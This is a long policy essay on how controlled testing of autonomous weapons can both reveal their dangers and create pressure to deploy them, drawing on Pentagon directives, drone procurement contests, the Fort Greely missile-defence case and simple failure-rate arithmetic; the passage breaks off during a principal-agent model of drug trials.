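# Testing Military Autonomy Under Controlled Conditions Without Speeding Its Deployment

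## Testing autonomous weapons under controlled conditions: the basic terms and the problem

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Armed forces try out such weapons in simulators, in laboratories and on test ranges before issuing them to units. They want to know whether the weapon works and whether it will kill the wrong people. People who want to buy the weapon can use the results of the same trials to argue that it is ready. Identifying the weapon's dangers without hastening its purchase depends partly on how the tests are designed and partly on who controls the results.

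A Swedish event in the winter of 2026 illustrates the problem. Scaleout Systems, an AI start-up, put its software on a low-cost BAE Systems Bofors loitering munition, a drone that searches an area until it finds something to attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone detected and located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. All the computing ran on board, without a radio link. A person pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. People had also set limits beforehand. Amir pointed out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) that the drone relied on a map a human had drawn.

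When Tom's Hardware described the event, no procurement order had followed. If an army staff now cited those 320 seconds in a request for five thousand drones, it would be citing a real result, but one mission cannot show what the drone would have done with an ambulance beside the engineering vehicle. Evaluators might then run that trial, find that the drone confuses the two vehicles at dusk, and report the problem to the engineers, who fix it. The weapon would then be safer, but it would also be easier to approve, because the fix would have removed the best argument against it.

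People will judge this outcome differently depending on how they view the weapon and what remains unknown about it. An official who wants the drone in service will see easier approval as the whole point of testing, while someone who suspects that the weakness at dusk was one of many will worry that the drone is being approved before enough is known about it.

### What the terms mean

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above follows Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's main policy on the subject. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view, since the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. The definition is broad enough to include missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines (although the directive exempts mines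 from its rules), and it does not require artificial intelligence. In 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which covers systems able to engage a target in a way that causes death. Lundgren and Wood also find this too broad, because an interceptor built to hit only missiles can kill people when the debris lands on a town.

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons matters a great deal in practice. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but naming a type, such as one model of tank, is not enough under the directive's glossary. On this reading, the Swedish drone seems autonomous, because people set the mission's parameters and the software chose the vehicle. If the design had always required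 a person to choose the vehicle on a screen, the same airframe would have counted as semi-autonomous and would not have needed the Pentagon's senior review. The wording remains in dispute, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update instead.

Military autonomy is a broader term than autonomous weapons. It covers every military system, armed or not, that chooses actions without step-by-step human direction, such as a self-driving supply truck.

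Testing a system means collecting data on it, and evaluating it means judging what the data mean for a decision. A range crew may report that a drone hit 18 of 20 vehicles, and an evaluator then has to decide whether that is enough. A demonstration is meant to show that a system works, whereas the outcome of a test is in doubt. The Swedish event was called "Winter Demo", and much of the public account of it comes from Scaleout's own video and posts. Trials in Ukraine come closer to a test because a drone can fail them. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes how the defence ministry and its technology accelerator, Brave1, required each drone to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it.

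A sponsor here means any company, programme office or command that gains if the armed forces adopt a system, such as Scaleout or BAE. The evaluator is the person or body that designs the test or judges its result, and is sometimes also the sponsor. Controlled conditions are those of a simulator, laboratory, range or exercise in which the evaluator sets the scenario, limits the harm and can stop the run. This includes a Swedish range with a standby pilot but not the Ukrainian front, where the ministry counts ten times as many AI-guided strikes as a year ago. Deployment, or fielding, means putting a system into operational use.

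### From simulation to use in the field

The order varies between programmes, and some steps overlap or repeat. The usual American sequence is simulation, developmental testing, operational testing, legal review and approval, and then monitoring once the weapon is in use.

Simulation comes early because engineers can run target-recognition software through thousands of invented scenes at low cost and without hurting anyone. The developer normally decides what to simulate and when the results justify a live trial. Those results are predictions and a list of conditions in which the software did badly, and a careful programme will use its live trials to test those conditions. Later, when the software changes, the directive requires testers to use simulation tools whenever feasible to check that the change has not damaged a critical safety feature.

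Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements, usually while engineers are still changing it. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) equates it with verification, the check of a system against its specification. The military service that owns the programme runs these tests and decides when to move to the next stage, while the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the metrics and assesses the risk of failure. The tests produce a record of measurements, such as detection ranges and false alarms, that is passed to the next stage. A weapon can meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification omits something important, such as ambulances.

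Operational test corresponds to validation, the check that the system does what its users need. American law defines it as a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat when typical military users operate it. Soldiers therefore operate the drone instead of the company's engineers. The Pentagon's operational test office approves the plans for the largest programmes and judges the results. For the newest autonomy projects, however, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Operational test produces a judgement of effectiveness and suitability, with supporting data.

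In a legal weapons review, government lawyers decide whether the armed forces may lawfully use a weapon, and under what restrictions. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the protocol's parties to review every new weapon in this way. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy, and the directive calls for a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. For an artillery shell, lawyers can work largely from the design and the intended use. An autonomous weapon does some of the sorting of targets from non-targets itself, so lawyers also need test data showing how often it sorts wrongly and in what surroundings. Lundgren and Wood add that a weapon that keeps learning in use, and so may alter its own program, almost certainly cannot go through the necessary testing. The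 system a unit fired might then differ from the one the lawyers approved. Time is also short for counter-drone weapons, which the Pentagon now wants reviewed within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

Senior officials then approve or refuse. By this point, a long series of trials has usually been summarized in a few pages, and the conditions attached to a result ("in daylight", "without jamming") are easily left out as reports move up to these officials.

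After fielding, the owning service must watch for changes in the software or the surroundings that call for new tests. This monitoring should catch problems that range testing missed, but there is some reason to doubt that it happens reliably. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, since there are more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

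### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Yet in June 2026 a defence official said, in a statement printed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's text supports CSIS. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

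The directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever purchasing route the programme takes. The tests must give confidence that the weapon functions against an adversary who adapts and tries countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Later changes to the system require further testing. The required standard is "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The directive sets no general figure for what is acceptable, which leaves much to the reviewers' judgement.

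Senior officials review a weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when a programme moves from maturing a technology to engineering a product. Before then, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that test plans are in place. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check that the tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions. An early experiment on a range needs neither approval. Some classes of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense can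 also waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) counts among the policy's significant loopholes.

It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that none had been required to, and when DefenseScoop (2023) asked again after the update, the Pentagon did not say. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what test evidence has satisfied the reviewers, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

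A strict procedure can also make approval easier. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, read the revised text as a way to bring such weapons into the arsenal. One person interviewed by Breaking Defense thought the text was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they would know which criteria they had to satisfy. This is the Swedish problem at the level of policy. A clear standard can stop the programmes that fail it, but it also removes a source of delay for the rest.

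By 2026, senators and Pentagon officials agreed that the directive was out of date, but they differed on why. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May, covered by Navy Times, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive's drafters had not anticipated. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and therefore one of the reviewers, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited growing capability, the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran, and expected the rules to distinguish levels of risk and to change more often. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was more concerned with who writes the rules, and thought that Congress, not private companies, should set the limits.

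The following month the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, as part of a push for faster adoption. No new directive had been made public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 text is the one that outsiders can read and hold officials to. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the existing review into its draft defence bill, with testing criteria and a repository for failures and near misses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described the House version as sparer and the Senate text's passage as uncertain. If the Senate text passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the review by reissuing its own directive.

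### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Anews reported that the convention's review conference in November 2026 ended by giving a group of government experts two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before the conference. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

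The instrument's content may matter as much for testing as its legal force. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit *unpredictable* autonomous weapons. A government accused of fielding one would presumably cite test results to show that the weapon behaves as expected. Such a ban would therefore make test data legal evidence and give sponsors another reason to want the data to look good.

### Three aims in one test

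The purpose of a test programme may be to learn how a system fails, to improve it, or to justify buying it. These purposes are separate in principle, but a single set of test runs can serve all three.

Suppose a drone has to find an armoured vehicle standing near a farm tractor in each of 100 test runs, 20 of them with the sun low. It attacks the tractor eight times, always in low sun. From the same data, an evaluator learns something useful about how the drone fails, the engineers get eight recordings with which to retrain the software, and the sponsor can truthfully tell the purchasing office that the drone never attacked the tractor in 80 runs with the sun high.

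The directive itself requires tests to show, before the weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a safety measure, but the same ability also makes the weapon more attractive to militaries, since a force that can retrain its drones quickly can keep up with an enemy who changes camouflage.

The aims lead to different choices about which runs to pay for. An evaluator who wanted to learn about failure would want far more than 20 runs in low sun, and would add smoke, dusk and a second tractor. A sponsor who needed a good figure by the end of the budget year would want fewer. Engineers trying to improve the software would ask for full sensor recordings, which a purchasing official hardly needs to decide whether to buy. The list of runs and the list of people who receive the recordings are therefore usually a better guide to a programme's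 purpose than its title.

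## How a test result creates pressure to deploy

A sponsor who can truthfully report 80 runs without a failure when the sun was high still needs someone to act on that result. During 2026 the Pentagon changed its rules on spending and approvals so that officials would act on such results sooner. An older case at a missile-defence site in Alaska shows that test equipment can itself become the deployed weapon. Soldiers who know that a system passed its tests may also rely on it in untested conditions. The resulting harm depends on how often the weapon fails, how often soldiers use it, and what they would have used instead.

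### Money that follows performance

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, along with an interim office, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it. Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the department will use realistic exercises, and combat when possible, to decide which autonomous systems to expand quickly. The project's leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. MeriTalk quotes their letter of 19 October: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut."

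There is a good case for tying funding to test results, since the alternative is to buy on specifications and promises. West and Strasiser wrote that their new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". In a passage in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, they added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Under their rule, a system that does badly should lose its funding. But a good score releases money, and that money puts the system into units.

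The Pentagon already buys small attack drones this way. In its Drone Dominance Program, companies bring drones to a base, military operators fly them, and the department orders from the companies that score best. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the first contest led to orders for about 30,000 drones, although only 24% of the drones in it reached ten kilometres. At the second, in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. All 11 models they flew at long range reached 15 kilometres. The department now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine companies at the top of the two rankings, one for deep strike and one for close-quarters fighting. The program does not require the drones to be autonomous weapons, but Project Agincourt would apply the same method to weapons that are.

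The improvement in range is probably real, though the two figures are not quite comparable, since one counts drones and the other counts models. More importantly, a contest like this is much better at finding the best drone on offer than at establishing whether that drone is good enough, because some drone always finishes first. Unless the organisers set a minimum score and commit to buying nothing if no drone reaches it, the result decides only whose drones the department buys, not whether it buys any. Officials publicised range, price and American supply chains, so a company preparing for the next contest has much more reason to work on those than to find out how its drone behaves near an ambulance.

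The contests probably did not cause most of the purchase of 90,000 drones. The programme aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027, so the department would presumably have bought many whoever had won. It also placed its first large order after a contest in which most drones fell short of ten kilometres.

For Project Agincourt itself, there is so far evidence only of intentions. The letter awarded no contracts and, as MeriTalk noted, gave no date for the start of operational testing. National Law Review expects most of the purchasing money to stay with the Army, Navy and Air Force. But West and Strasiser committed the project to an initial capability by 1 October 2027 in a memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They also wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want,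 Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The October deadline means that any exercise meant to guide the command's first choices has to take place within about ten months of the memo.

### The burden of refusing

A test result can also pass from one approving office to another. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems (the jammers, interceptors and sensors that protect bases from hostile drones). More and more unauthorised drones had been appearing over American bases, and he wanted defences in place faster.

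Suppose the Army has tested an interceptor at a desert base, and an airfield elsewhere now asks to use it. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the memo, the official who handles the airfield's request must use the Army's existing documents to speed up the decision. Once one service has reviewed the interceptor's safety for a particular use, the others may not repeat that review unless a significant change has made the interceptor more dangerous. If testing points to low or manageable risk, the official is to issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval, so that the airfield can start using the interceptor while others finish the paperwork. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If the official has not answered within 30 days, the airfield must notify Hegseth's front office.

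A revised version of the memo followed in November. It instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction was narrow and mostly concerned which lawyers handle completed legal reviews.

Most of these rules are sensible individually. Paying for the same safety trial twice is wasteful, and an unprotected base can lose aircraft and people during a long review. Together, though, the rules shift the burden of proof. Previously, the people who wanted the interceptor had to show that it was safe enough for their airfield. Now the official who doubts it has to show, in writing and by a deadline, that the Army's result does not apply. A desert trial is poor evidence about an airfield beside a town, but the official must still persuade others that the town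 makes this a different use case, and might reasonably decide that an interim approval is less trouble. Interim approvals also tend to be hard to withdraw once a unit has trained on the equipment and stopped looking for an alternative.

A small trial for one base may therefore be used to justify approvals at many others. Warnings can spread the same way. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quoted Hegseth's plan for the task force to keep a repository of technical data, common hazard assessments and approved mitigation measures. If the Army's evaluators record that the interceptor confuses gliders with drones, the airfield should be able to read that warning. It will be there only if the evaluators tested for the confusion, and they also need to describe the trial conditions clearly enough for an outsider to notice what the trial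 left out.

The memo is unusually explicit about the pressure on the people who approve weapons, but it has limits. It leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and authorises no compromise of public safety, according to the department's own release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Many of the systems it covers are sensors or jammers rather than autonomous weapons. Neither Vincent nor ExecutiveGov names a system that entered service because of the memo.

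### Deadlines and waivers

The Pentagon's artificial intelligence strategy sets deadlines for its projects. On 9 January 2026, the head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued a memo launching seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Swarm Forge, brings together elite units and technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project leaders must show progress to senior officials every month, and the intended users had to give a first demonstration by 9 July, six months after the memo.

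The strategy also bases decisions about what to fund and what to drop mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. Planners whose exercises lack meaningful AI face a review of their budgets. Hegseth also gave the department's AI office 30 days to define what he called deployment velocity metrics, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. On this schedule, an evaluator who finds a serious fault in June makes the project late.

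The strategy asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also calls for eliminating "blockers", in a sentence that lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the drafters counted testing itself as a blocker, though the sentence could also refer to obstacles that slow testing down.

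A new monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It cannot waive operational testing of major programmes, which Congress requires by law. The senior review and the tests in Directive 3000.09 rest mostly on the department's own policy, so on a plain reading they seem open to waiver. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, discuss the board at some length but give no example of it waiving a weapon test. They think many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the department removed them without building up the staff and facilities to evaluate the systems that came through.

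Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and has made no statement about the projects' status. However, Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that Swarm Forge had scheduled a demonstration in Florida for 22 to 26 June, with 25 companies chosen from 133 submissions. It is unclear whether the department held it as planned or counted it towards the deadline. Either way, the department had settled on the next stage of spending before anything had flown in Florida, because it intended to put the selected companies, including those that would only observe, on contract to continue the work.

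A missed deadline is some evidence that such schedules don't reliably push weapons into service. The schedules do create pressure to deploy, but the engineering can still run late.

### The test bed at Fort Greely

The United States deployed a weapon at Fort Greely, an Army base in Alaska, before it had a convincing test result. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration proposed placing five interceptor missiles in silos there by 2004. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that uses its own sensors to steer into an incoming warhead in space. Human operators control the launch, so the case is more a precedent for the politics of testing than for autonomy.

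The administration called the site a test bed and asked Congress to fund it under research and testing. The label mattered legally because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia let the United States add a test range only if the range could not defend the country. But officials said openly that they might use the site as an "emergency defense".

In *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*, Gronlund and Wright argued that the silos at Fort Greely had no use in flight testing. The United States does not launch long-range missiles from inland sites, for safety reasons, and a senior missile-defence official had told the Senate that the programme did not intend to launch from Fort Greely during testing. The programme replied that the silos would let it check communications, rehearse maintenance, see how fuel aged in the Arctic, and prove that neighbouring missiles could fire in a salvo without interfering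 with one another. Gronlund and Wright answered that these tasks are part of getting a deployed site running, and that the programme could not prove a salvo would work using silos it was not allowed to launch from.

They also compared the plan with what the Pentagon's former test director, Philip Coyle, had asked for. Coyle wanted realistic decoys, less advance information for the defenders, and several interceptors against several targets. All four intercept tests up to then had used the same flight paths, and the defenders had known what the warhead would look like. The Alaskan silos would have helped with none of this. A smaller part of the plan, extra silos at the existing ranges in California and the Marshall Islands, would have helped with the multiple targets. Checking which of the evaluators' open questions the new equipment could answer is a good way to tell a test facility from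 a deployment.

In 2002 the administration announced that it would field the missile defence system by late 2004. In February 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that no component due for fielding by September had been flight-tested in its deployed configuration. The Missile Defense Agency installed six interceptors at Fort Greely between July and November. In its report *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, the Pentagon's test office judged that the data were too limited to characterise the system with confidence, but credited the test bed with "some limited capability" against a missile from North Korea. Both supporters and opponents of the deployment could therefore quote the report.

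The following year GAO described the system's performance as "uncertain and unverified". In the next two attempts to hit a target, the interceptor failed to launch. The agency reorganised its test programme but still installed more interceptors. The acting head of the test office told a House subcommittee that confidence in the system was lacking, SpaceNews reported. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), the agency fielded nearly all of its interceptors before their design had achieved a successful intercept.

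The administration wanted a defence at Fort Greely, Alaska, by 2004, and calling it a test made it easier to fund and to justify under the treaty. Few of the results were good, so the case does not show that good results speed deployment. But the defence stayed in place despite the bad results. Once a missile is in its silo, officials who want it out have to argue for giving up a defence, however doubtful, and Fort Greely's critics never won that argument.

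### Trust beyond the tested conditions

A weapon's test record also affects the people who use it, often secondhand. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 laboratory experiment. Participants performed a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without. In a monitoring task, those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events when it failed to prompt them, and followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

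The experiment supports part of the claim that passing a test leads to over-reliance. People leaned on an aid that was usually right, and telling soldiers that a weapon passed a test is one way of telling them it is usually right. But the participants were not soldiers in combat, and the experiment did not examine whether a certificate from a test range has the same effect as experience with the machine. It is plausible that a certificate would lead soldiers to over-rely on a weapon, but this is an inference.

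In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the losses partly to a largely automatic mode in which crews learned to trust the system's output. They add that a Defense Science Board task force found that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions stopped holding. The Patriot's decades of testing may have contributed to the crews' trust, although the automatic mode and the lack of any way to check the data would be enough to explain it.

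Exercises carry a similar risk because they closely resemble operations. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes joint exercises as a bridge between laboratory trials and deployment. At Talisman Sabre in 2025, allied forces used AI tools to combine sensor data during live-fire and amphibious manoeuvres. Kreps values the quick feedback from operators, but warns that results may overstate readiness if the exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of a real opponent. A staff officer who has watched a tool work for two weeks in Australia will find it hard to treat the tool as unproven under jamming.

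People can also trust a system too little. Kane and Chaudhry argue that soldiers stop using systems whose failures nobody has mapped, and that commanders field only systems that have passed tests they trust. Kane and Chaudhry want more testing because they want more adoption. If they are right, even an honest test increases use, though it might at least increase use in the right places if operators know the conditions under which the system was tested.

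### When testing raises or lowers the number of failures

Suppose soldiers use a weapon N times, and it hits something it should not have in a share p of those uses. The expected number of failures is N × p. Testing usually lowers p, because engineers repair what evaluators find. It may also raise N by the routes above. The expected number of failures rises if N grows by a larger factor than p falls.

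Suppose a weapon fails in 4% of uses and soldiers would use it 1,000 times, giving 40 expected failures. Testing and repair reduce the failure rate to 1%. The weapon then becomes popular and soldiers use it 6,000 times, so the expected number of failures rises to 60. More people die by mistake even though each use is much safer. At 4,000 uses, the expected number of failures would have stayed at 40.

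This result assumes that the armed force would have used the weapon only 1,000 times without the test. If it was going to use the weapon 5,000 times anyway, there would have been 200 failures without the test and 60 with it, so the test prevented 140. The break-even point is 1,500 uses, which would also produce 60 failures at the 4% failure rate expected without the test. An evaluator who believes the force would have used the untested weapon more than 1,500 times should expect the test to reduce failures, even if it also leads the force to use the weapon more.

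Those who test weapons to restrain them and those who test to field them often disagree about how many weapons would have entered service without the pressure a good result creates. This number is hard to establish because it describes something that did not happen. To show that a test caused a deployment, one would want a record of officials who were undecided, saw the result, and changed their plans. It would also help to compare similar programmes with and without tests. The American cases provide neither kind of evidence. They document rules that reward a good result and punish delay, which is evidence of pressure but does not show how many deployments depended on it.

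The sum must also include q, the failure rate of whatever the weapon replaces, which may be an older missile, an artillery barrage or a human analyst. Suppose an armed force will carry out 6,000 attacks regardless, using the older method whenever it does not use the new weapon. The table gives the expected failures for two values of q.

| Choice | Old method fails in 0.5% of attacks | Old method fails in 2% of attacks |
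|---|---|---|
| Unimproved weapon (4%) in 1,000 attacks, old method in 5,000 | 65 | 140 |
| Improved weapon (1%) in 1,000 attacks, old method in 5,000 | 35 | 110 |
| Improved weapon (1%) in all 6,000 attacks | 60 | 60 |

Once the weapon fails in 1% of uses, wider use lowers harm only if the old method fails more often than that. In the right-hand column it does, and the best choice is to switch entirely. In the left-hand column, testing the weapon and then using it everywhere gives 60 failures, compared with 65 without testing. A sponsor could truthfully say that the programme had saved lives. But improving the weapon and keeping its use to 1,000 attacks would have given 35 failures, so the expansion cancelled most of the benefit of the repair.

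Real values of p and q are scarce. Kane and Chaudhry give one pair, from a 2024 evaluation by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. So p was 40% and q was 16%, and in 1,000 identifications Maven would make about 400 errors and analysts about 160. At those rates, replacing the analysts with Maven would have increased errors. The figures are two years old, however, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed. A person may also catch a wrong identification before it leads to a wrong strike. But there is less time to catch it as N grows, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven.

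Cheap weapons may also add attacks instead of replacing them. A commander with 60,000 inexpensive drones will probably attack some targets that would not have justified a missile. In the earlier example, the old method fails 2% of the time and 5,000 extra uses followed the test. If all 5,000 are additional attacks, failures rise from 40 to 60, as in the first calculation. Testing lowers the total only if more than 1,000 of them replace attacks by the old method.

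The failure rate p also varies with conditions. The 1% applies to the operating envelope, the conditions for which there is evidence of acceptable behaviour. If soldiers trust the weapon enough to make 2,000 of the 6,000 uses outside those conditions, where it still fails 4% of the time, there will be 120 failures instead of 60. This overreliance is a form of automation bias, and it is a reason to suspect that failure estimates from a test range are too low.

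N × p does not capture every harm. It counts a burnt tractor and a crowded bus as one failure each. Kreps recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, whose air-defence system had performed as designed, misread ambiguous signals and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. One failure of that size outweighs many small ones. Software failures also tend to cluster, because 6,000 drones running the same program will make the same mistake on the same foggy morning. This clustering raises the chance of a disaster without changing the expected number of failures. A cluster of wrong strikes near a border could also draw another state into the war, and N × p would not include the deaths that followed.

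The formula also leaves out what the weapon achieves when it works. A base that shoots down an attacking drone may save dozens of people, which is what Hegseth has in mind when he treats delay as a risk. Anyone who counts the lives saved by the new weapon also has to count those the old method would have saved.

A trial's effect on rivals may matter most. If a successful trial persuades another state to field its own version, with less testing and a failure rate of 4%, 2,000 uses by that state add 80 failures. That is more than the improved American weapon produces in all 6,000 uses. But the rival might have built the weapon anyway, in which case the trial caused few or none of those failures.

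## The incentive to demonstrate success, and how to counter it

All of these calculations depend on p, the weapon's failure rate, and the people who supply the estimate often gain when it is low. They rarely need to lie to get a low estimate, because a sponsor can pick a clear day for the trial, or stop after the third good run, and then report everything that happened. Two simple models from economics and statistics help explain when sponsors gain from doing this. The models were developed mostly with drug companies and prosecutors in mind, but both apply to weapons with some adjustment.

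### Demonstrations and experiments

On 17 July 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the nuclear power stations in England and Wales, drove an empty train at 100 miles an hour into a steel flask of the kind it used to move spent fuel. Millions of people watched on television, and the flask held. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, telling the cameras afterwards that people who were not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything.

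The sociologist Harry Collins had already used the crash in a 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, to distinguish experiments from demonstrations, which can look the same to spectators. Experimenters do not know how the test will come out, and they learn from a failure. Usually only specialists are watching, and they then argue about what the result means. People who stage a demonstration have practised until they know what will happen, and they want to convince an audience.

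By that standard the train crash was a demonstration, and the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* calls it one. Engineers had spent about four years on the flask and had run more than a hundred tests on components and models. *SMASH HIT ! MAGNOX LESSON FOR TODAY* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) remarks that these tests are less well remembered than the crash. The evidence for the flask was real, but the public saw the part from which the engineers had least to learn. Greenpeace objected that the board had chosen a locomotive with a fairly soft nose and had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon so that it could not dig into the ground. Television viewers could not have noticed these choices, whether or not they mattered. A general watching a drone hit a vehicle is in much the same position if nobody mentions that the engineers parked the vehicle on bare concrete.

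Collins's other case went the opposite way. In December 1984 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remotely piloted airliner in California to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fireballs, in what they called the Controlled Impact Demonstration. The aircraft came down crooked, a steel post cut into one of its engines, and it burned in front of the cameras. Most onlookers concluded that the additive had failed. Its supporters replied that the crash had been much harsher than planned and that the fire would have been worse with ordinary fuel. The organisers had staged an experiment but called it a demonstration, and the audience judged it as one. A spectacular test can therefore mislead its audience about an idea's merits, whether the test succeeds or fails.

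Many weapons trials combine testing with demonstration, for example two weeks of real testing followed by a day for visitors. One way to tell the two apart is to find out whether the organisers decided beforehand what they would do if the weapon failed.

### When a useless product is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) begins with a drug company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. The company can pay $10 million for a trial. A good drug passes 80% of the time, and a useless one passes 5% of the time by luck. This 5% is the test's false-pass rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate.

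Suppose a company knows its drug is useless, but the drug has a 5% chance of being approved after a $10 million trial. If approval would earn the company $100 million, that chance is worth $5 million, so the company would lose $5 million on average and doesn't run the trial. The regulator then approves only good drugs. If approval would earn $1 billion, the same chance is worth $50 million, and the company gains $40 million on average by testing the drug.

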